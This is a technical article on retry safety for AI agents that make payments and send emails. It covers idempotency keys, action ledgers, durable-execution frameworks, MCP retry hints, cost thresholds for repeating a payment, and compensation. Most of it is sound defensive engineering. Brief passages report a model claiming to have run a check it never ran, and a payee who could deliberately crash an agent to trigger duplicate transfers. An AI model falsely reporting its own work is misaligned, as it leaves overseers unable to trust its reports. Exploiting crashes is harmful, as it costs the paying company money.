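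Calculating the key from the arguments can also cause a lost action. Suppose the company owes the supplier 900 euros for each of two invoices, 4471 and 4472, and the payment request contains only the amount and the account number. Both requests then have the same key. The bank answers the second request with the first one's success response, without making another payment, and the agent reports that it has paid an invoice that is still open.

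Using one key per customer or supplier has the same fault. Under Stripe's rules, a second payment of a different amount would at least produce an error, because the parameters have changed, but one of the same amount within the key's lifetime would appear to succeed without being made.

Using a new key for each attempt gives no protection against duplicates. Models sometimes create one by altering the old key. Li observed agents adding "-retry1" to the key when they repeated a request, which made the repeat look like a new payment.

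A harness could instead derive the key from the workflow step, such as "run 83, step 2". The key stays the same if the restarted agent follows the same steps in the same order. But a model may pay the supplier at step 2 on one run and look up the supplier's address first on another, which moves the payment to step 3 and gives it a different key. A new session may also start a new run number, which would change the key too.

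The most stable basis for a key is usually the action the user approved. If the user approves one payment for invoice 4471 and one confirmation email, the harness can create the keys "4471-payment" and "4471-confirmation" and attach the matching key to every attempt, even if the model rewords the email. In Zhu and colleagues' model of recovery, each operation similarly has a target, intent and key that stay the same across repeated attempts.

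The table compares these choices in three situations. It assumes that the receiver still has the key stored and that the payment request contains only the amount and the account number.

| Basis of the key | Agent forgets the email and rewrites it | Restarted agent pays at a different step | Two invoices, each for 900 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Duplicate email | Duplicate payment | Both paid |
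| Supplier | No duplicate | No duplicate | Second invoice unpaid |
| Arguments | Duplicate email | No duplicate | Second invoice unpaid |
| Workflow step | No duplicate if the step is the same | Duplicate payment | Both paid |
| Approved intent | No duplicate | No duplicate | Both paid |

A key based on intent can still allow duplicate payments. If the user forgets having asked and approves the invoice again, a harness that creates a new intent for every approval will pay twice. Using the invoice number in the key prevents this, but a genuine second payment for the invoice then needs another identifier, such as an instalment number.

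The harness must also match each tool call to the right intent. It can use the invoice number for invoice payments, but for email it may have to rely on the model's description of the message. If the model labels a payment reminder "4471-confirmation", the receiver could reject the reminder as a duplicate.

When an agent rewrites an email but keeps the old key, the receiver's response depends on whether it compares the contents. A service that follows Stripe's rule would return an error because the parameters have changed. This prevents a duplicate and gives the agent a clue that it sent an earlier request. But if the agent then retries with a new key, it sends the second email. Li suggests that the harness fix one key for each intent and replace any different key the model supplies on a repeat. The harness can also save the original text and resend it unchanged.

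If a harness loses every local record but still has the task, it can recalculate a key derived from a business identifier, such as "4471-payment", but not a random key. This only helps while the receiver retains the key. The harness also has to follow a fixed rule, because a model that makes up the key might write "4471-payment" one time and "invoice_4471" the next.

### What agent protocols provide

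Many agents reach outside tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers can mark a tool with the annotation idempotentHint, which the MCP documentation defines as a statement that repeated calls with the same arguments have no additional effect on the tool's environment. Nuxt, a framework for building websites, uses the hint in its example of a tool that deletes a user account by the account's identifier.

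The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog says that a client, here the harness, can treat a tool with this hint as "Safe to retry on failure". Without the hint, the client should assume that repeating a call is unsafe. The hint is not a guarantee, and clients must treat it as untrusted unless they trust the server that provides it. It also covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, so it does not help if a model rewrites an email before retrying. It cannot carry a key or state how long the receiver will recognise one.

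Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) does not list a standard idempotency key among the additions in the current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026. Every request has an ID, but it cannot serve as a key because if the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client must send a new request with a new ID. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

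The July version also removed a feature that let a client reconnect and collect messages it had missed. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which covers calls over the web, a server must treat a closed response stream as a cancellation. It should stop work as soon as practical and must not send any more messages about the request. If the bank has already paid invoice 4471 when the connection breaks, the acknowledgement can no longer arrive.

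An optional extension for long-running tasks helps somewhat by letting the server give the client a handle, which the client can use to ask for the result later. But if the handle is lost, the client cannot ask for a list of tasks, because the redesigned extension has removed that function.

A repeated call can also be part of normal operation. A tool may stop to ask for missing information, such as the user's confirmation, and the client then resends the original call with the answer. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a different ID for this second call. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that resuming the tool is therefore a retry, and quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". A payment tool must either ask its question before it moves any money or recognise that the second call continues the first.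 The protocol lets a server include its own identifier in the exchange to link the two calls.

At least one draft change to MCP, *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), proposed a standard idempotencyKey parameter so that a client could repeat a tool call with the same key after a timeout. The proposal closed without becoming part of the protocol. In the same month, the MCP blog listed five open proposals for tool annotations or related features, with titles about topics such as trust, secrets and governance, but not keys.

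A tool can require a key as an ordinary argument, so developers don't have to wait for a standard. Munjal recommends this to people who build MCP tools. The model would normally fill in that argument along with the others, so the harness should supply the key or correct what the model writes.

Some protocols for agents that spend money have gone further than MCP. AdCP's software includes a store for the receiving server that holds keys and the fingerprints that reveal altered requests. Boson Protocol lets agents make purchases recorded on a blockchain. Its guidance for developers is to give every call that changes something a key, and to save the key before making the call. The suggested key for a purchase combines the offer, the buyer and a number for the intended purchase, so the same buyer can accept the same offer twice.

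That number must be fixed when the agent first decides to buy. If a forgetful agent instead counted its existing purchases and used the next number, its first purchase would be number 1 and its accidental repeat would be number 2, so the repeat would have a different key.

Boson's instructions also leave the check to the buyer's software, which looks up the key in its own records and reads the blockchain before making the call. A commit that lands after the check can therefore still lead to a duplicate purchase.

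## Keeping the record outside the model

An idempotency key protects invoice 4471 only if the harness still has the key when it repeats the request. The harness also needs a record that there is a request to repeat. It can keep both in an action ledger.

### The ledger step by step

Each entry in the ledger has a key, the exact request and a status, which is "intended", "sent", "confirmed" or "failed". For invoice 4471, the harness works as follows:

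1. When the user approves the task, the harness writes two entries, "4471-payment" and "4471-confirmation", both with the status "intended".
2. When the model requests the payment, the harness saves the exact request, changes the status to "sent", and waits until the change is on disk.
3. The harness sends the request to the bank with its key.
4. When the bank replies, the harness saves the reply and changes the status to "confirmed" or "failed".
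5. The harness passes the reply to the model, which then requests the email. The email goes through the same steps.
6. After a restart, the harness settles every entry still marked "sent" before it lets the model act. It can ask the receiver what happened, or send the saved request again with the same key.

"Sent" really means "may have been sent", because the harness saves this status before the request leaves.

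| When the harness crashes | Ledger after the restart | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| Before it saves "sent" | Payment intended | The bank has not paid, so the agent can pay |
| After it saves "sent", before the request leaves | Payment sent | The payment is in doubt |
| While the request is on its way | Payment sent | The payment is in doubt and may still happen |
| After the bank pays, before the harness saves the reply | Payment sent | The payment is in doubt |
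| After it saves the reply, before the model sees it | Payment confirmed, email intended | The bank has paid, and the agent still has to send the email |
| After it marks the email as sent, before the mail server replies | Payment confirmed, email sent | The bank has paid, but the email is in doubt |

The ledger looks the same after three of these crashes, and only the bank's records show which one occurred. But the ledger preserves the key needed to find out. The "intended" entries also protect against lost actions, because the email stays on the list until the harness sends it.

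*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends the same order of work. The paper catalogues design decisions, based mainly on Joshi's own desktop harness, Crewroom. Crewroom logs any call with side effects before the tool starts and logs each result before showing it. If a crash leaves a call without a result, the restarted model receives "outcome unknown, check before repeating" in place of the result. Some other harnesses do not continue until a person acknowledges the interrupted work.

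Crewroom gives the same message for a call that never started, which causes an unnecessary check but no other harm. A more serious limit is that it passes each log entry to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk. The entry survives if the harness crashes, but may not survive a power cut. If a power cut erased the "sent" status of invoice 4471, the agent could pay it twice, so a payment ledger should wait until each entry is on the disk before continuing.

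A timeout should leave an entry at "sent", not change it to "failed". In one of Joshi's tests, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and completed its side effect.

Two restarted harnesses can also find the same email marked "intended" and both send it. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, measured a similar failure by having several processes resume the same paused run at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the action that was waiting for approval, and in the other four, nearly all did. The fix was to have each process claim the approval in a shared store before acting, so only one could proceed.

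### Replaying a run from its log

*Durable execution* extends this idea from single actions to a whole program by logging the result of every step. After a crash, the software runs the program again but takes the results of finished steps from the log. The programming library documented in TanStack's *Replay and resume* looks up each step's identifier in the log. If it finds a result, it returns that result. Otherwise, it runs the step and logs the result.

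For invoice 4471, the agent's loop has four steps: the model chooses to pay, the bank pays, the model chooses to email, and the mail server sends the email. If the harness crashes just before the last step, the restarted loop reads the first three results from the log instead of contacting the model or the bank again, and then sends the email.

The log must include the model's choices because calling the model again may produce different ones. Temporal (2025), which makes durable-execution software, gives the example of an AI travel agent that books flights to Whistler and crashes before it finds a hotel. If the agent restarts without its log, it may choose Japan and book a second set of flights. *LogAct* (2026), which describes a logging system for agents, concludes that recording only an agent's inputs is not enough to recover the agent.

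An agent that repeats a payment request with even a small difference can pay twice. *ACRFence* (2026), a study of agents that restore checkpoints, describes an agent that repeats a transfer with a newly generated identifier, so the bank treats it as a new transaction. A dishonest payee who controls one of the agent's tools could deliberately trigger the crash that leads to the repeated transfer. None of the 12 major agent frameworks surveyed in the study enforces exactly-once effects for tool calls.

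If the harness crashes after the model responds but before logging the response, it can safely call the model again, provided it never acts on an unlogged response. The second response may differ from the first, but the harness carries out only the one it logs. For similar reasons, Mistral AI classifies model calls as safe to repeat.

Replay doesn't stop an agent from repeating actions it took after the checkpoint it returns to. *AgentRewind* (2026), for example, makes a new call to the model after restoring a checkpoint. If that checkpoint was saved before a payment, the model may request the payment again.

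The harness should therefore keep the ledger intact when it rolls back the context. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that does this with an append-only log and records each rewind as a new entry. The model's context then contains only the history before the rewind point, but the record of the payment remains in the log for the harness to check.

### What Temporal, Restate and LangGraph run again

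Temporal's software calls a step such as a payment an *Activity*. According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, a completed Activity doesn't run again during replay, but the software records it as completed only after it reports back. If the process running the Activity pays invoice 4471 and crashes before reporting, Temporal waits for a time limit to pass and then runs the payment again, unless the developer has allowed only one attempt. Temporal's *Activity Execution* explains that the software relies on the time limit because it doesn't detect such a crash directly.

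Temporal guarantees that an Activity "will be observed as completed exactly once", although it may run several times. As with Kafka, this guarantee covers the system's own record, not the bank's ledger. For outside effects, the guarantee is at-least-once by default, or at-most-once if only one attempt is allowed.

If one Activity both pays an invoice and sends an email, a failed email makes Temporal retry the whole Activity, including the payment. Temporal therefore recommends smaller Activities, along with a key made from the identifiers of the run and the Activity. Like any key based on a run, it stays the same across retries but changes with each new run.

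Restate, another system for durable execution, stores the result of any operation a developer wraps in its `ctx.run` function. If Restate loses its connection to the agent during the payment, it starts a new attempt while the old one may still be running. Restate's *Journaling results* warns that the system discards the old attempt's result but cannot prevent its side effects. A developer can tell the old attempt to stop, but this doesn't cancel a request that has already reached the bank, so the payment may happen more than once unless the bank accepts a key.

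*Durable AI Loops* (Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman, 2025) promises end-to-end idempotency when one agent calls another through Restate, which manages both ends of the call. The promise doesn't extend to an agent's call to a bank, because Restate doesn't manage the bank's end.

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agents, divides a program into *nodes*. LangChain's *Durable execution* explains that a resumed program restarts at the beginning of the node where it stopped. Within that node, LangGraph reads the saved results of finished operations that the developer marked as *tasks*, and runs everything else again. If one node pays and then emails, a crash during the email can cause a second payment unless the payment is a separate task. A task that started but didn't finish also runs again, so LangChain recommends using a key or checking for an existing result.

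LangGraph also lets developers choose when it saves progress. With the "sync" setting, it saves each step before starting the next. With "async", it saves while the next step runs, so a crash may lose the latest result. With "exit", it saves only when the run ends or pauses, so a crash loses all progress since the last save. Even with "sync", a crash after the payment but before the save can leave the payment unrecorded.

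Actual behaviour can differ from these documented rules. Khan tested five agent frameworks using scripted programs instead of a language model. LangGraph 1.2.9 didn't repeat finished actions after a pause for human input, but after an abrupt crash it repeated even work it had already recorded. According to CrewAI's documentation, the framework resumes without repeating completed work, but version 1.15.2 repeated finished steps that had side effects. The test code is not yet public, which makes these results harder to check.

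Amazon's cloud company, AWS, lets developers choose how to handle the gap between the effect and the log entry. By default, its durable-execution software starts a step without waiting for confirmation that a START entry was logged, and it reruns an interrupted step. In the other mode, the software waits for that confirmation and, after an interruption, reports an error instead of repeating the step. This protection applies only within each attempt, so the developer must also turn off retries to keep the step from running again.

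The second mode, with retries off, guarantees that a step runs at most once, not exactly once as AWS's *Idempotency and retries* claims. If the crash comes after the START entry but before the payment request is sent, invoice 4471 stays unpaid.

### Ledgers and notes

Many agents also keep notes on their own progress. The model could write "about to pay 4471" before each payment and "4471 paid" afterwards, but nothing forces it to. The harness handles every tool call, so it can record each one without relying on the model.

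The model's notes can also be false. Joshi once saw a model claim to have run a check that it had never run, and found no harness that detects such claims as they occur. A ledger entry comes from the actual request and reply, though it can still be wrong if the harness has a bug or the tool returns a misleading reply. The model should be able to read the ledger but not edit it, so that it cannot mistakenly mark an unsent email as sent.

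However, a ledger covers only what passes through the harness. If the agent runs a script that pays ten invoices, the harness may record one command and no individual payments. It also won't record a payment that an accountant makes by hand. Notes are still useful for information the harness can't capture, such as why the agent postponed an invoice.

### Putting the ledger back into the context

After a compaction, the harness should copy the relevant ledger entries directly into the new context, because a summarizer can drop or change them. Joshi recommends restoring the user's rules and the facts that the harness has measured from their original source. When Joshi tested this in Crewroom, the facts survived three deliberately poor summaries in a row. But Joshi found that Crewroom's list of changed files could come back empty after a restart, so the harness should load a payment ledger from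 storage and never reconstruct it from the conversation.

For invoice 4471, the context needs only two lines, "4471-payment: confirmed, 900 euros" and "4471-confirmation: intended". If the agent has paid thousands of invoices, the harness can include only the unfinished entries and give the model a tool for looking up the others.

The model may still overlook these lines, so the harness should check every tool call against the ledger. If the model requests the payment again, the harness can return the saved reply without contacting the bank. This prevents a duplicate payment even when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from the summary.

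| Summary | Ledger | What the harness or agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "4471 still open" | Payment confirmed | Not pay again |
| "Supplier emailed" | Email intended | Send the email, unless someone sent it another way |
| "4471 paid" | Payment sent, no reply | Settle the payment with the bank |
| "Supplier returned the money, user wants to pay again" | Payment confirmed | Create a new entry with a new key after confirming the user's request |

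The ledger should take precedence over the summary on what the harness sent and what reply it received. In the last row, both can be correct, because the ledger records the first payment and the summary contains a later instruction from the user. The ledger cannot override the bank's own records, because the bank may have reversed a payment since confirming it.

### Xu's fault-injection study

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a ledger by deliberately causing failures. The full version of Xu's harness checked authorization, kept a ledger, and sent keys that the receiver enforced. After a crash, it checked the receiver's records to settle unfinished entries, a step called *reconciliation*. The receiver was a small database that could add an alert, update a ticket, or move a case to a new state if the case was in the expected state. It counted effects separately from the harness's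 ledger.

Two language models had produced 96 responses to 24 invented cases before the tests, and Xu reused those responses throughout. The results therefore concern the harness and not the models' decisions after a failure. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, including 4,000 without faults on each. The other trials covered ten classes of fault:

1. invalid or outdated authorization
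2. a crash after the harness reserves an action in its ledger
3. a crash before the action takes effect
4. a lost or delayed reply after the action takes effect
5. a crash after the effect but before the ledger records completion
6. a failure to save evidence of the result
7. a failure to record completion in the ledger
8. a pause, restart or sudden stop
9. a repeated request or duplicate delivery
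10. tampering with the saved evidence

The main counts were the same on both operating systems.

| Outcome | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized effects | 0/100 | 100/100 when the harness continued despite invalid authorization |
| Repeated effects | 0/200 | 117/200 in each of three simpler versions |
| Orphaned effects, which have no completed ledger entry | 0/170 | 170/170 without the ledger functions |
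| Successful recovery | 300/300 | 200/300 without the ledger functions |
| Ambiguous outcome after a crash that followed the effect | 0/100 | 100/100 without reconciliation |
| Tampering detected | 89/89 | 0/89 without sealed evidence |

Xu removed four functions together, including the one that records completion, so the 170 orphaned effects, which had no completed entry, were almost inevitable. The fall in successful recoveries is more informative, although the test cannot show which of the four functions mattered most. The receiver still enforced keys without these functions, and none of 300 trials produced a repeated effect.

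The version without reconciliation also produced no duplicates, but after a crash the harness reported the outcome as ambiguous, because it neither checked the receiver's records nor obtained the missing reply. The action had in fact happened in all 100 of these trials.

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate payment but doesn't show whether the first payment happened. If invoice 4471 is marked "sent" after a crash, the agent can repeat the request with the same key without paying twice. But if it assumes the payment is complete, it may email the supplier about money that never left the account. To find out whether the payment happened, the harness must check the entry against the bank's records.

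Xu couldn't verify the lost and delayed replies in the original trials, so the table leaves them out. In later trials designed for these faults, the simpler versions repeated effects in 66 of 100 cases, while the full version repeated none. Of those 66 repeats, 34 were ticket updates, which may have left the ticket unchanged, and 32 were extra alerts. The simpler versions never repeated a case transition, because the receiver rejected a second request once the case had changed state. Without reconciliation, the outcome was again ambiguous in every completed trial.

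The full version was much slower than the simplest one, completing 3 operations per second compared with 20.6 on Windows, and 41.9 compared with 318.8 on Linux. It also marked an action as complete only if it had saved evidence. When saving that evidence failed, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

These results come from one harness and a receiver that Xu built to support it, and the work has not been peer reviewed. The tests on the two operating systems used the same inputs and code, so they don't independently confirm the results. A bank that ignores keys or hides recent payments would give the same harness less protection.

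## Choosing between checking, waiting, repeating, undoing and asking

A harness restarts and finds the payment of invoice 4471 still marked "sent". If the bank honoured idempotency keys, the harness could send the request again with the same key. But this bank ignores them and treats every request as a new payment. The agent can still look for the payment, wait, ask someone, pay again or leave the invoice alone.

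### When to repeat an unprotected payment

Let D be the cost of a duplicate payment and L the cost of a lost one. D covers the work of recovering the money and the risk that the supplier keeps it. D is usually less than 900 euros, because the company will probably get the money back. L covers the late fee and the trouble of handling a reminder. Let p be the probability that the original request has paid the invoice or still will.

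- If the agent pays again, it makes a duplicate payment with probability p, so the expected cost is pD.
- If the agent stops, the invoice stays unpaid with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L.

Paying again is cheaper if pD is less than (1 − p)L, which means

p < L/(L + D).

Only the ratio of the two harms matters. If they are equal, the agent should pay again whenever the original payment probably failed. If a duplicate payment is nine times as bad as a lost one, the agent should pay again only if the chance that the original went through is below 1/10. For the confirmation email, a lost message may be worse than a duplicate, since a second copy does little harm. If it is nine times as bad, the agent should resend the email unless it is more than 90% sure that the first one went out.

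The rule still applies when the second request might fail. If that request takes effect with probability r, the risk of a duplicate and the chance of replacing a lost payment are both multiplied by r, so the threshold stays the same. The threshold is lower if both requests are likely to fail for the same reason, such as a blocked account. Repeating is then less likely to work when the first payment has failed, so p has to be lower to justify it.

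Suppose D is 100 and L is 40, so the threshold is 40/140, or about 0.29. Past timeouts at this bank suggest that p is 0.7. Paying again would cost 70 on average, compared with 12 for stopping, so the agent should not pay again unless it learns more.

### What an empty read-back is worth

The agent can search the bank's list of payments. Suppose the search misses a real payment 20% of the time and never shows a payment that didn't happen. If it shows the payment, the question is settled. If it shows nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the bank has paid:

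(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.14/0.44 ≈ 0.32.

This is still above 0.29. If the agent searches again, and the second search misses payments independently of the first, another empty result gives

(0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.028/0.328 ≈ 0.09.

| Evidence | Probability that the bank has paid | Expected cost of paying again | Expected cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 70 | 12 |
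| One empty read-back | 0.32 | 32 | 27 |
| Two independent empty read-backs | 0.09 | 9 | 37 |

The agent should therefore pay again only after the second empty result.

A single read-back has no value here if the agent cannot make another one. The agent would stop without it and would also stop after an empty result, so its expected cost is 12 either way. With two read-backs, it pays again only if both are empty, and the expected cost falls to 2.8. An agent that plans only one step ahead would see no benefit in the first read-back and might never make it. After two empty results, a third independent read-back would lower the expected cost from about 8.5 to about 1.7, so it is worth making if it costs less than about 6.8.

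### Two looks at the same stale list

The second calculation assumes that the two searches miss payments independently. That is a poor assumption if they miss payments because the list is out of date.

Suppose the bank's list usually updates at once, but a backlog delays one entry in five by an hour. The agent searches one minute after the timeout and again a minute later. A backlog that hid the payment from the first search also hides it from the second. Once the first search came back empty, the second was certain to do the same whether or not the bank had paid, so the probability that it paid stays at 0.32. An agent that treats the searches as independent calculates 0.09 and pays again, and about a third of these repeat payments are duplicates.

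The second search can be useful without being fully independent of the first. If m is the chance that it misses a payment the first one missed, the probability that the payment was made, given two empty results, is 0.14m/(0.14m + 0.3). This is below the threshold when m is below 6/7, so the second search must have more than a one-in-seven chance of finding a payment the first one missed.

Real services have delays of this kind. Stripe's *Search* advises against searching for a charge immediately after making it, because new data normally takes up to a minute to become searchable. During outages, results can be up to an hour behind, according to Stripe's *Search charges*. An outage may also have caused the timeout, so the search could be least reliable when the agent needs it.

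A different query can avoid the delay. Stripe's list functions return new charges without it, but Chargebee's *Read consistency* warns that a new record may be missing from a list and recommends fetching the record itself. An agent that never received a reply may not have the identifier it needs to do that. Whoever sets up the harness therefore has to find out which query to trust at each service.

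Even a perfectly current list cannot show a payment that the bank has yet to make. Suppose the original 0.7 consists of a 0.5 chance that the bank has already paid and a 0.2 chance that the request is still in flight. If the list shows no payment, the probability that the payment will still go through is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. The agent shouldn't pay again, and it won't learn anything new by searching again immediately.

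### Waiting

Waiting can resolve a request in flight, but it makes a second payment safe only if the agent knows how long the request can be delayed, as Li's first proposition implies. If the limit is ten minutes and the list of payments lags by two, the agent has to wait twelve minutes before it searches the list. Waiting only two minutes is not enough because the lag begins when the bank makes the payment, which may be long after the timeout.

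If the agent has a good estimate of the delay but no firm limit, waiting can still reduce the risk. In the last example, suppose that half of the requests in flight take effect and appear in the list within five minutes. An empty result after five minutes then leaves a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, which is just below the threshold. But delays recorded on ordinary days are a poor guide to delays during an outage. If the agent has no idea how long requests can take, it can't tell how much risk remains after waiting an hour.

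Waiting can also make a payment late. If the invoice is due at 17:00 and the twelve minutes end at 17:05, the company may owe a late fee even though the agent did everything correctly. Zhu and colleagues point out that waiting for one uncertain step can use time that another step needs. The agent can pay invoice 4472 while it waits, but it should hold the email confirming payment of 4471.

### Asking a person

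Suppose the interruption and delay of asking someone count as a loss of 10, and that the person can settle the matter. After one empty read-back with no further search available, the agent's best choice without asking loses 27 on average, so asking is worthwhile. If a second independent search is available and adds almost nothing to the loss, the agent should try that first, since it reduces the expected loss to about 6.

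When an agent asks a person whether an action went through, the quality of the answer depends on what that person can see. In Li's simulated services, the operator can see what happened to every write that returned an error, and answers after 15 simulated minutes. An accountant who opens the same delayed list of payments that the agent checked learns nothing more. Someone at the bank might find the request in a queue, and might even be able to cancel it.

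How the agent phrases the question also matters. If it asks "May I pay invoice 4471?", someone who knows only that the invoice is due may well say yes. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a consultant describes adding an "are you sure?" step to an agent that schedules meetings. Such a step can catch a meeting with the wrong person, but it can't show whether an earlier payment attempt worked.

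Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handover to a person list the requests sent, their known effects, the outcomes still possible, the remaining work, the permitted next steps and the resources already used. For invoice 4471, the agent should give the time and amount of its payment request, say that the bank never replied, and explain that the payment may still appear. The person can then see that approving another payment might pay the supplier twice.

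The person may not reply before the deadline. Silence is no evidence about what the bank did, so p doesn't change, and the agent should do what it would have done if it couldn't ask. The developer should decide this in advance so that the agent doesn't treat a missing answer as permission.

### Stopping with an honest "unknown"

If none of these options is good enough, the agent can stop and report that it doesn't know whether the action happened. A useful report on invoice 4471 would state that the agent requested a payment of 900 euros at 10:02, received no reply, found no payment at 10:03, and has neither paid again nor emailed the supplier.

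Such a report can also reduce the cost of a lost payment, perhaps from 40 to 5, if someone reads it the same day, checks with the bank and pays the invoice by hand. The threshold then drops to 5/105, or about 0.05, and the agent should stop even after two independent empty read-backs. The reduction is lost if the agent reports the invoice as paid or as failed, because nobody then has a reason to check whether the first payment went through.

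"Unknown" can be the right report even when the task is complete. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulated cases, the intended effect had taken place, but the service offered no way to look it up. The recovery software didn't report success because what it had observed was equally consistent with failure. Zhu and colleagues count such outcomes separately from completed tasks, and they don't count a handover to a person as completion either.

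While the agent is unsure whether it paid invoice 4471, it can still pay invoices 4472 and 4473 if the account has enough money for all three. The confirmation email for 4471 has to wait.

### Undoing a duplicate

If the agent pays twice, it can ask for a refund. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applies this kind of repair to database transactions that run so long they hold up other users. It proposes splitting such a transaction into a *saga*, a sequence of smaller transactions, so that other work can run between them. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions repair what the completed steps did.

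As a saga, the task would have two steps, paying the supplier and sending the email. A refund compensates for the payment, and the closest equivalent for the email is a second email correcting the first. Paying first makes sense because if the payment fails, the agent has no email to correct.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would have existed without the original transaction. Compensation aims to leave in place later transactions that relied on the original. If the supplier sees the extra 900 euros and ships more goods, a refund doesn't bring the goods back.

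The agent also needs the right information to undo an action. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* recommends recording how to undo each step during the original work. For a payment, the ledger should keep the bank's payment reference and any deadline for requesting a refund.

A refund request can time out too. If the agent repeats it, the supplier may return 1,800 euros, which leaves invoice 4471 unpaid. The invoice also ends up unpaid if the agent requests a refund for a suspected duplicate when the bank has paid only once. The agent should therefore confirm that both payments exist before requesting a refund, and the refund needs its own ledger entry and, where possible, its own key. Microsoft also notes that a compensation is eventually consistent, so the agent may not see the refund straight away and must not request another for that reason.

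Being able to undo a duplicate affects the original decision because it lowers D. If the company can reliably recover a duplicate payment at a cost of 20, the threshold rises from 0.29 to 40/60, or 0.67. The agent should then pay again after a single empty read-back, when p is 0.32. But as Li notes, "a refunded double charge was still charged", so D must include the harm done before the refund arrives, such as an overdrawn account that causes another payment to fail.

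Refunds are not a reliable way to undo bank transfers. Rubrik, which sells a tool for rolling back agents' changes to files and databases, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

### Holding actions back

An agent can avoid some repairs by delaying an action until it knows that the action should go ahead. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe software that does this between an agent and its tools. Developers label each tool's actions according to whether, and when, the software can undo them:

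- *Reversible* actions, such as a refundable booking, run at once. If the task fails, Atomix runs their compensations.
- *Bufferable* actions, such as writing a local file, wait in a buffer. If the task fails, Atomix discards them.
- *Irreversible* actions, such as emails and bank transfers, wait until the task succeeds. The agent receives a notice that the action is in a queue.

A *transaction* is a group of actions that must succeed or fail together. The surrounding program closes the transaction once all of its calls have finished, and Atomix rejects any later additions. Atomix then releases the irreversible actions only when no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. For example, if another agent is still changing a supplier's account details, the transfer to that supplier stays in the queue.

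To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which an agent requested an email that should never go out. The task later failed for one of five reasons, such as a tool error, a timeout or outdated information.

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0/500 |
| Compensation after the fact, as in a saga | 400/500 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200/500 |
| No protection | 500/500 |
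| Atomix with the email labelled wrongly | 300/500 |

In a matching set of trials where the email should go out, every method delivered all 500 emails, so Atomix didn't succeed just by blocking everything. Compensation did badly because it starts after the email has been sent. Two other methods that hold the email until a final confirmation also sent none of the invalid ones, so the benefit comes from the delay and isn't unique to Atomix. The researchers built all the alternatives themselves, and they argue that Atomix needs less setup code for each tool. The last row shows how much the result depends on a developer choosing the right label.

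Delaying an action does not resolve a lost reply. It reduces the number of payments that turn out to be mistakes, but the agent may still not know whether a payment it sent went through.

The delay can also interfere with the task. If the confirmation email has to include the bank's payment reference, the agent can't write it while the transfer is in the queue. A developer could put the payment and the email in separate transactions, but then one could succeed and the other fail.

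Even within one transaction, Atomix has to release the transfer and the email one after the other. If the email fails permanently after the transfer has gone out, Atomix reports a *partial commit* listing what happened and what didn't. No software above the tools can ensure that actions at an arbitrary bank and mail server succeed or fail together. Mohammadi and colleagues also state that their prototype runs in a single process and doesn't provide full exactly-once protection against crashes.

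Atomix relies on other software to check whether an action makes sense given where its contents came from. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into the release step. It records which earlier results went into each pending action and examines the whole chain before releasing anything. The check is meant for problems such as a message that contains a secret from a log file, but a developer could use the same record to hold an email saying "we have paid" if the email isn't based on a reply from the bank.

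### Acting only when every possibility is safe

The cost threshold lets the agent risk a duplicate payment if the risk is small enough. Zhu and colleagues use a stricter rule, which lets the agent act only if the action is safe in every situation consistent with its evidence.

Their recovery software keeps a set of possible states. A state includes what has already happened and what is still in flight. After each action a and observation o, the software updates the set:

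new set = {f(s, a) : s is in the old set and obs(s, a) = o}.

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a, and obs(s, a) is what the agent would then observe. The software compares obs(s, a) for each possible state s with the actual observation, discards the states that don't match, and updates each remaining state to f(s, a). The comparison covers the whole observation, including its time and whether the reply is final. If no state matches, the software reports a contradiction and stops.

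Suppose the bank's list is always current and there are three possibilities for invoice 4471: the request never arrived, the bank paid at once but its reply was lost, or the request is still on its way and the bank will pay in minute nine.

| What the agent has observed | Possibilities left | Would paying again be safe? |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout | Never arrived; already paid; in flight | No |
| An empty list in minute one | Never arrived; in flight | No |
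| An empty list in minute ten | Never arrived | Yes |

In minute one, the rule forbids another payment even if there is only a 1% chance that a request is in flight. The agent may use probabilities to choose among safe actions, but not to justify an unsafe one. If the bank accepted a key that was still valid, repeating the request with that key would be safe in all three rows.

The software applies the same standard to claims of success. It certifies a task as complete only if the goal holds in every state that is still possible and will still hold after all pending requests have settled. If the bank has paid invoice 4471 but a refund request is pending, the task isn't complete. If the software has no information about when a request will settle, it treats that request as pending however long it waits, so the task may have to end as unknown.

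Zhu and colleagues compared ways of choosing among the safe actions in 37 simulated cases. A planner that looks up to six decisions ahead completed 28 with certification. Two sets of fixed rules and a method that looks one step ahead also completed 28 each. The planner saved about 2% in simulated fees compared with one set of rules, but took 9.5 seconds of total computing time, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules. An earlier version of the planner did slightly worse than the rules because, in one case, it kept waiting when it should have started a compensation, and missed the deadline.

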